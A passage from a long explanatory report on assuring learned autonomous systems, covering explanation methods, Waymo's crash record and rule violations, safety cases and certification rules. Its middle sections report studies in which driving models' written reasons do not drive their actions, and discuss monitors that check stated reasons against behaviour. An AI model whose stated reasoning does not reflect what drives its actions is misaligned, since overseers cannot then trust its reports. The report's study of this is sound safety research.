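where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a, the minimum is over all actions, and V(s) is the expected future reward if the network follows its own policy. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, the state gets a weight of 0.1. If the worst is worth 0, the weight is 10, so the tree tries a hundred times harder to copy the network there.

A tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score on a version of the game Pong. The researchers also proved that a tree for a simpler version of Pong never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. A tree that matches the network's score can still make different decisions, because the weighting lets it differ from the network where the choice matters little.

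A proof about the tree therefore guarantees nothing about the network, so the benefit comes from installing the tree in the network's place. A program can easily check 769 nodes, but a person would struggle, as readers did with precise formulas in the capture-the-flag experiments. The trees also take a few numbers as input, such as the position of the ball. A tree that took camera pixels as input would have the problem described in the TaxiNet case, that a single pixel has no clear meaning.

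### The smallest change that alters a decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set this out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The changed input x′ minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the original input x, subject to the decision f(x′) being different from f(x).

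Suppose a car following the safe-distance rule from the Uber case brakes because it is 40 metres behind another car and the rule requires 43.2. One counterfactual is that it would not have braked if the gap had been 3.2 metres longer, and another is that it would not have braked if it had been driving 0.55 metres per second slower. Which change is smaller depends on how the engineer weighs metres against metres per second.

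The smallest change to a camera image that alters the model's decision is usually noise too faint to see. Finding it reveals a weakness but explains little, so researchers restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a pedestrian. Of the older methods, this one suits accident investigation best, because investigators want to know what would have had to be different for the car to brake. They would need the recorded input and the exact model weights in use at the time.

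### Changing the reason, or the scene

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the decision. A match between the stated reason and the action cannot establish this, because the image may have led the model to write "stop for the red light" and, separately, to brake.

A driving model might write "slow down for the pedestrian" as it brakes for a crosswalk. A tester can keep the picture and replace the sentence with "accelerate, the road is clear". If the car brakes exactly as before, the sentence was not controlling it. The tester can also remove the pedestrian from the picture and let the model write a new reason. If the new reason no longer mentions the pedestrian but the car still brakes, something else caused the braking, perhaps the road markings.

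*CausalDriveBench* (2026) applied the first test to Alpamayo 1.5. For the same scene, it inserted reasons calling for emergency braking, a turn and hard acceleration, and the model planned nearly identical paths each time. The paper found that the reason had no measurable influence under any condition. In a second model, OpenREAD, the reason had a slight influence, but only without the picture. The paper calls the reasons "functionally decorative".

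A sentence that contradicts the picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so a model could ignore it and still use its own reasons normally. Hiding the picture partly addresses this problem because it leaves less to contradict. It is also reassuring that one wrong sentence doesn't make a car speed up towards a pedestrian. The test measures how much a model relies on its reasons, and strong reliance is safe only if the reasons are good.

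*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that most of the models it tested stated a better plan than they carried out. The Alpamayo models instead drove better than their stated plans, so the study concluded that ignoring those plans was arguably right. It suggested that Alpamayo can do this because the part that plans the path has access to the model's internal record of the images as well as the words, and can work from the images alone.

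*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a different approach tried earlier by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasons, pictures and prior information in text form. Planning could remain strong without the reasons or the pictures but got worse without the prior information, so they proposed that the reasons are a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". But comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a given model's path depends on the content of its reason. The newer study therefore changes the reasons directly and, in a separate test, removes an object that matters to the decision from the picture.

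Small changes to the image can also alter a model's actions while its stated reasons stay the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened with the first Alpamayo, in some cases causing collisions.

These results seem to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that training with reasons improves driving. Both can be true if learning to write reasons trains the network to detect what matters in a scene, and the path then depends on what it detects rather than on the written reasons. *Seeing Is Not Steering* similarly argues that a driving score alone can't separate the effect of the stated reasoning from the effects of whatever else the model learned with it.

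Researchers have found the same gap in robots, which *Do What You Say* (2025) defines as a mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures reliance by cutting the reasoning short after each step and recording how far the resulting action is from the final one. If the action is the same after one step as after all five, the other four did not change it. A faster version of the system, which acts while still reasoning, generally scored lower, probably because its reasons lagged behind events.

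### Trying to make the reasons count

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) built a dataset labelled for faithfulness, checked an AI judge of consistency against human annotators, and trained a navigation planner by reinforcement learning. It also built a benchmark of counterfactual scenes. Unlike a measure of agreement, such a benchmark can show whether the behaviour responds to a change in the scene.

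*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training labels from a planner that follows written rules rather than from a human driver. The reasons come from the planner's record of which constraints applied and which options it rejected. These labels are true by construction, but a network trained on them could still learn to produce the reason and the path separately, so it would need the same tests.

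Operators can monitor a driving model with a program that compares its stated reason with its path much faster than a person can read. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) built a test set for such monitors from 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulation. The set has no examples of three manoeuvres, including pulling over, because the model rarely or never gave reasons for them.

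A mismatch between a model's stated plan and its driving doesn't show which is wrong. The Alpamayo models drove better than their stated plans, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch might often flag the better choice. It would also raise no alarm if the model overlooked a pedestrian, wrote "keep going, the road is clear" and kept going. On present evidence, an operator would do better to rely on a monitor that checks the path against measured distances and speeds.

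### Whether safety needs an explanation at all

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that people should be able to understand the model that makes the decision. A separate explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because one that did would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

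The Tempe investigation partly supports her argument. Uber's software worked in separate, readable steps, so the NTSB could trace the failure through them and Uber could change the ones responsible. But readability did not prevent the crash, because nobody had noticed the faults beforehand. Her argument is also harder to apply to camera images. She pointed to networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, but nobody has shown that such a network can drive a car through a city as well as the best black-box models.

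By contrast, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should put more weight on whether a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They say that checking outcomes is more practical than explaining a complex process, and that a poor explanation can make people trust bad advice. They still favour explanations where the burden of providing them is reasonable, and do not want testing to become an excuse for secrecy.

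KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) offers an example for their side. Its driving model is designed without written reasons and has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1. The developers report that it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator, although its training data included about seven hours of scenes made for that simulator.

The developers also had to understand how such models fail. A model that receives the car's speed can learn simply to maintain it, and then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, they withheld the speed during the first stage of training, until the network had learned to interpret the scene. They found the problem and the solution through experiments, without using explanations from the model.

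Enough testing would settle the dispute, but the arithmetic at the start shows that no maker can drive enough miles before release to measure a low death rate. Each update also makes the earlier driving record weaker evidence. Knowing why a system behaves well would help to justify applying that record to new conditions, but only if the explanation is faithful. Both sides therefore need the same experiments, in which testers change the scene or the stated reason and observe what the car does.

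Makers would have to repeat those experiments for each release. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with smaller models trained from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027. Such a model could copy Alpamayo's sentences and paths without learning any connection between them.

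## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: a good crash record and repeated rule violations

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive almost the same distance, 275 million miles, without a death to match human drivers. Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on the same streets, but they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway work zones, sometimes after Waymo had released software meant to prevent it.

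### How the crash comparison works

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark for the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that involves contact with one of its driverless cars, whoever was at fault. This includes crashes where the car had stopped in the road, but not those where it was in a valid parking space.

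| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its researchers build the benchmark in four steps:

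1. Collect police crash reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, keeping passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look 1.8 times as safe.
3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
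4. For injuries of any severity, allow for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so each reported one stands for 1/0.68 = 1.47.

Without the correction in the fourth step, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo claims that at least 841 people avoided injury because of its cars. That figure is the number of crashes the benchmark predicts minus the number that happened, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction, it would be about 510. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those comparisons.

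Waymo's safety estimates are less certain for rarer outcomes. A 95% reduction in serious crashes means about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Koopman objected to the company's claim that it was already saving lives in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. It now gives ten times as many rides, which cuts the estimate to about two years.

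The method has passed peer review, but the newest peer-reviewed comparison covers only 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark. The later figures come from Waymo itself, although it publishes the data so that others can check them.

All of these figures pool many software releases. Waymo rightly says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, but the fleet has grown enough to make some splitting possible. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars now cover nearly 4 million a week. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, 14 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that a release does better than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in less than four weeks, so a release that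 stayed in service for a month could provide enough data to assess it separately on serious injuries, though still not on deaths.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This removed scrapes that only a company with a legal duty would report, and left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rate for Waymo as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

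According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, by 71% in Los Angeles and by only 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin it was 4% above. Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, a distance over which an average human driver would have had two or three crashes, so the Austin figure means little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

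The written accounts are a weak point because the operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the accounts from all companies and compared the results with the boxes ticked on the same forms. In 26 crashes the form showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model gave the same result from the text in only 7. In 237 of 512 crashes where the form listed a police agency, the text did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. Human readers may have missed reportable crashes for the same reason. But even if Teoh and colleagues overlooked half of them, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

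Jang also examined a simpler explanation for the low injury figures, that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. About half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes he compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The airbag figures are good evidence, at least on whether the cars avoid violent crashes.

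Another objection is that average human driving is too low a standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its cars in simulation with a model of a sober driver watching the hazard, but a real crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The closest substitute is a study by Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The study found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

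Raw crash counts are much less useful than rates per mile. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of California's 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in 2026 up to 19 November. Without mileage, this mostly shows that Waymo has the most cars. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile fell.

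### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports six such cases in Atlanta and 20 in Austin by 1 December.

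Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, but Austin's school district recorded another violation after that date. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses until the company could guarantee compliance. The district says Waymo refused. Asked about the investigation, Waymo cited its overall record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. In December it recalled over 3,000 vehicles because they could slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. A recall for a software fault means filing a notice of the defect and updating the cars.

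On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, this time after a remote assistant's error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

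On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Neither NHTSA's statement nor Waymo's shows whether the fix helped. Suppose the cars committed 20 violations in the three months before an update and 25 in the six school months after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 4.2. Waymo's clean record since March is also inconclusive, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

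### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it suspended those rides after its cars drove into construction zones. One passenger told CBS News that his taxi sped up in a work zone with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software could fail to recognise closed ramps and work zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall notice described more than a dozen incursions and that freeway service resumed later in the year. In September Waymo extended freeway service to Austin.

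On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the new incidents followed corrective action after the May incidents.

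Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market on the same day, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents were "largely isolated" and caused no injuries or collisions. The ban was still in force on 19 November and lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can respond properly to work zones and emergency vehicles.

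### Why an average hides a rare situation

Waymo's crash record is not evidence that its freeway driving is safe, because the benchmark, the published crash rates and the IIHS study all exclude freeways. The comparison does cover encounters with stopped school buses, but it counts a violation only if someone is hurt or an airbag opens.

Some invented figures show how little the average would move. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, mishandles one in 500 of these encounters, and injures a child in one of every 100 it mishandles. Over 271 million miles, that would mean about 54,000 encounters, about 110 violations and one injured child. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes in that distance. One more would raise its injury rate by about half a percent, and the reduction would still be 82%.

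In January a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child who had run out between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. That collision belongs in the injury statistics, but they don't include the incident on 12 January when a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin.

Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, said after the IIHS study that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but one recorded rule violation is enough to prove that the system can fail in that situation, and every car in the fleet runs much the same software. Three cars entered the closure on Route 101, probably because of the same fault, whereas three human drivers might have made separate mistakes. Shared software also means that a good fix reaches the whole fleet at once.

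Human drivers also pass school buses, as five vehicles did in Austin. A fair comparison would require the share of bus encounters in which each kind of driver commits a violation, not just the number of violations.

### The assistant as part of the system

In the January case, the software stopped the car and sent an assistant the right question, so a test of the software alone would have recorded a success up to that point. The violation happened because the assistant answered wrongly and the design let that single answer outweigh whatever the cameras had detected. The system under test therefore has to include the assistants, the video they see and the time they have to reply.

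Suppose a car asks for help in 5% of its bus encounters and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. If the car always follows their answers, the wrong ones cause a violation in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of encounters, or one in 1,000. Even a perfect software fix would not reduce that rate, so if the original failure rate was one in 500, half of the failures could remain.

An obvious fix is to keep the car stopped after one assistant answers "Yes" but require a second assistant to confirm a "No". If the two erred independently, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 questions. But they would be watching the same video, and glare that hides the lights from one would probably hide them from the other. Knight and Leveson's programmers made shared mistakes for a similar reason. Waiting for a second answer would also keep the car in the road longer.

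Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with the industry's best practice. An audit of procedures is useful, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the remote assistants' answers. To measure that, testers would have to mix questions whose answers they already know in with the real ones.

### How many clean encounters a fix needs

If the system handled one encounter in 500 wrongly before a fix, it would take about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. This follows from the rule of three, under which the upper bound on the rate after n such encounters is about 3/n, and that has to fall below 1/500. If one violation occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 2,370 encounters.

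A good fix can fail this test. If the update halves the rate to one in 1,000, the chance of 1,500 clean encounters in a row is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The update would have to cut the rate to about one in 14,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

If Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, 1,500 encounters take 7.5 million miles, which the fleet would cover in about two weeks of term. But collecting this evidence on the road means testing the fix around real children. The Austin school district raised essentially this concern when it asked Waymo to keep its cars away during loading times until the company could vouch for them. Completing all 1,500 encounters without a violation would also show only that the violation rate is below one in 500. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a violation, or more than seven years at the same pace.

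Engineers can reach large numbers of encounters sooner with simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving, provided the encounters differ in ways that matter. Replaying one bus on one street 1,500 times is close to a single test. The tests should include buses half hidden by lorries, buses across a wide road, low sun behind the lights and children who come back for a dropped bag. Work zones vary even more because crews set them up anew each night, which may be why the corrections Waymo made after May did not prevent the incursion in November.

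The test also has to check the right thing. Waymo's recalled cars often slowed or stopped first, so F[0,5](speed = 0), "the car stops within five seconds", could have passed them. A better requirement is

G(stopped at an active bus → (speed = 0) U[0,300] (signals off))

which says that once the car has stopped, it stays stopped until the signals go off, here within five minutes. The January car violates this formula, as it should, even though a person gave the wrong answer.

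For an update already on the road, such as the one NHTSA is examining, investigators can compare violations before and after it, but they need the number of bus encounters in each period. If the two periods have equal numbers of encounters, 12 violations before and 8 after is weak evidence of improvement, because an unchanged violation rate would give a split at least that favourable 25% of the time. With 15 before and 5 after, that probability is 2%.

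### Regression testing

A fix can improve how the car handles school buses and still make it drive worse in other situations. Regression testing checks for this by rerunning old tests after every change. For a driving system, the tests are mostly simulations of recorded or invented scenes, including every past failure.

Suppose the software stops for a bus when it calculates at least a 50% chance that the bus's signals are on. Lowering the threshold to 20% makes it miss fewer buses with their signals on but stop unnecessarily more often. In one day, a fleet might meet 1,000 buses with their signals on and 50,000 parked buses, yellow lorries and the like.

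| Threshold | Active buses missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% | 1 | 50 |

The change prevents one violation and adds 45 sudden stops in moving traffic. For Waymo, those stops could lead to rear-end crashes, where its record is weakest. Its cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, other vehicles struck the automated car about eight times as often as it struck them.

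An engineer can at least foresee the effect of a threshold, but retraining a learned controller changes thousands or millions of weights together and may affect its behaviour in scenes that have nothing to do with buses. For example, TaxiNet's testers found that extra training on the runway crossing made one network worse overall.

Averages can hide such losses. A release that repairs 60 scenes and breaks 10 scores better than its predecessor, but someone still has to examine the 10 it broke. The old tests also become less informative as developers tune each release to pass them, so a sensible team keeps some scenes out of development. No regression suite contains situations that nobody has thought of. Waymo's tests may have included few or no scenes of a police car weaving across the lanes to slow traffic before the car on Interstate 280 encountered one.

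### The safety case

A developer brings these pieces together in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states something about the system, for example that the car stays behind a school bus with active signals. Evidence is what the developer has measured, such as results from simulated encounters and track tests, and the assistants' error rate. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, including why the tested buses resemble the ones on the road. Smaller claims support larger ones, up to the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

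*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) sets out Waymo's approach, in which the top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks this risk down into hazards from the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates, and sets acceptance criteria for each. Every candidate release must meet these criteria before it carries passengers, and a separate analysis examines whether the criteria and the process are adequate. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check after the fact. It reasons that if the record is good, the process that approved the releases was probably sound and should work in new places too.

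That last step is doubtful. The crash record is evidence that the process works on the streets and in the situations that account for most of the miles. But the comparison included no freeway miles, and school buses hardly affect it, so good results elsewhere don't show that the process works for either.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Koopman led the drafting. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. It lists hazards and common pitfalls that the developer must either address or explain why they don't apply, and it calls for independent assessment. It also requires the developer to keep measuring after release whether the claims in the safety case hold. This suits a system that changes often, because the developer can revise the parts of the case that an update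 affects, although identifying those parts is difficult for a retrained network.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Her main example was the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed key dangers. Leveson would prefer engineers to start by asking how the system could cause harm.

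Defenders reply that this describes a badly made safety case, and that independent reviewers paid to find flaws can correct the bias. They are partly right, but reviewers still depend on what the developer chooses to measure. Waymo's response to the school-bus investigation shows how easily this bias arises. When asked about buses, the company cited an injury-crash figure that was accurate and favourable but had almost no bearing on the question.

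One protection is to decide before the release what would count against a claim. Suppose the developer claims in its safety case that the car mishandles fewer than one school bus encounter in 100,000. If the claim is true, the developer should expect at most 0.2 violations in 20,000 encounters, and the chance of two or more is below 2%. The developer could therefore commit to withdrawing the claim at the second violation and keeping the cars away from school buses until it had a new claim.

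## Approval rules for learned systems in aviation, medicine and road vehicles

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Waymo could send its school-bus update to its cars without a federal regulator's approval. Aircraft and many medical devices need a regulator's approval before use, as do cars in Europe and Japan. Each approval is based on evidence about one version of a product, so regulators also need a rule for later changes.

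| Field | Main evidence | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: learning assurance | Records of the data, the training and the checks on the trained model | The model stays frozen, and retraining it is a design change |
| Medicine: predetermined change control plan | Tests of the present version and a plan for later ones | The maker can make the planned changes without a new review |
| Road vehicles: UN regulation | Audited safety management, a safety case and tests | The maker monitors and reports, and significant changes go back to the authority |

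### From requirement to line of code

Regulators normally expect airliner software to meet DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in 2011. Its demands grow with the harm a fault could do, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A, where a fault could destroy the aircraft. At the higher levels, engineers must be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement. A simple ground warning might have this chain:

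1. System requirement: warn the pilot if the aircraft is within 30 seconds of the ground with its landing gear up.
2. High-level software requirement: ten times a second, compare the height with the distance the aircraft would descend in 30 seconds.
3. Low-level requirement: give the warning if the gear is up and the height is less than 30 times the rate of descent.
4. Code: one "if" statement with those two conditions.

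An inspector can follow the chain downwards to confirm that the code implements every requirement, or upwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. The ground warning needs three tests for this: both conditions true, only the gear down, and only the height too great.

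A neural network passes these traceability and coverage checks too easily. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Every line traces to the requirement "calculate the network's output", and a few inputs are enough to run all of them. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, of which there are about 13,000, and no requirement explains any individual value. An inspector therefore cannot find unwanted behaviour by looking for lines of code that no requirement explains.

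The entries in the original ACAS X lookup table were computed, as a neural network's weights are, but each entry follows from stated penalties and probabilities through an equation, so an engineer can check it by recalculating it. An individual weight can't be checked this way because there is no correct value to compare it with.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need before learned components could be used in safety-critical aircraft systems.

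### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, replaces the missing links with evidence about how the model came to be, which it calls learning assurance. A NASA talk from 2021, Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, lists it beside explainability and safety risk mitigation as parts of the agency's first guidance. The guidance has since grown, but the main steps are these:

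1. Define what the model must do and its operational design domain.
2. Set requirements for the data, including its accuracy, its origin and how well it represents that domain. Keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. Train the model, recording the choices made.
4. Verify the trained model on the test data, including its stability when inputs change slightly.
5. Convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because rounding can change its outputs.
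6. Test it as part of the whole system.

For TaxiNet, the second step might involve dividing the domain into four times of day, three kinds of weather and five stretches of runway, which makes 60 combinations. If the network made no errors on 300 independent test pictures from each combination, or 18,000 in total, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1% in every combination. Pictures taken on clear afternoons would include the aircraft's own shadow, so this test would probably expose the shadow problem even if nobody had thought of it. The 60 combinations might still miss some conditions, such as a runway that is wet after the rain has stopped.

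Under the explainability objectives, developers and investigators need enough information to find out why the model produced an output, while pilots need an explanation they can use in the time available. As the driving models showed, a plausible explanation may have no influence on the action, so an applicant would also have to show that the explanation is faithful.

EASA also lists performance monitoring and configuration control, meaning control over exactly which version is in use, as part of the evidence.

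The agency began turning this guidance into rules with the proposal NPA 2025-07, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), and includes both supervised learning, where the training data comes with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, where it does not. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

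Manufacturers also need an accepted way to meet such rules. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing one since 2019, designated ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 under the title "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI" (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In a presentation to the FAA that month, the two organisations gave June 2026 as the target for publication (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

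EASA's guidance and the joint standard do not permit learning in operation. They cover models that learn during development and stay frozen in service. This restriction makes sense because evidence about an adaptive flight controller quickly becomes outdated. Retraining a network changes the aircraft's design, and EASA has to approve the change if it is major. Controllers that learn by trial and error are a further gap, even when frozen, because there is no set of correct answers to test them against. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on them for June 2027.

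### A plan for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this could mean a new review for each retraining. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without asking again. The agency's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

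- A description of the modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the results it must achieve.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of an intensive-care monitor that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The figures below are invented. The current model detects 90% of unstable episodes and gives ten false alarms per bed per day. The maker plans to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The retraining protocol sets aside 1,000 recorded episodes and allows release of the new model only if false alarms fall and the 95% confidence interval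 for detection lies entirely above 88%.

The retrained model detects 912 of the 1,000 episodes and gives six false alarms per bed per day. The standard error is √(0.912 × 0.088/1000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval begins at about 89.4%. The model passes, so the maker can release it and keep the records. The maker would need a new review before claiming that the model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because the plan covered only reducing false alarms.

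A weak protocol could let a worse model through. A model that really detects only 88% of episodes has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the maker trained 20 such models and tested each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%, so the protocol should limit the number of attempts. It should also compare every release with the original. If each release only had to come within two percentage points of the last, five releases could lower detection from 90% to 80%.

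The FDA had accepted such a plan before the law changed. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse without ultrasound training take pictures of the heart, and the agency's AI action plan the next year drew attention to the device's change control plan. Public summaries can show that a device has a plan, but it is much harder to establish how the maker later uses it, because changes made under the plan produce no new submissions for outsiders to count. The number of authorised plans is therefore poor evidence of how many repairs reached patients sooner or how many updates made a device worse.

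The guidance also allows updates that the software makes automatically and versions adapted to one hospital. An adaptive system could therefore qualify in principle, if the maker can specify in advance what may change and how the software will test each change before using it.

### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard about malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, as in the Tempe crash, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards come from inadequate specifications, limits of the technology or foreseeable misuse.

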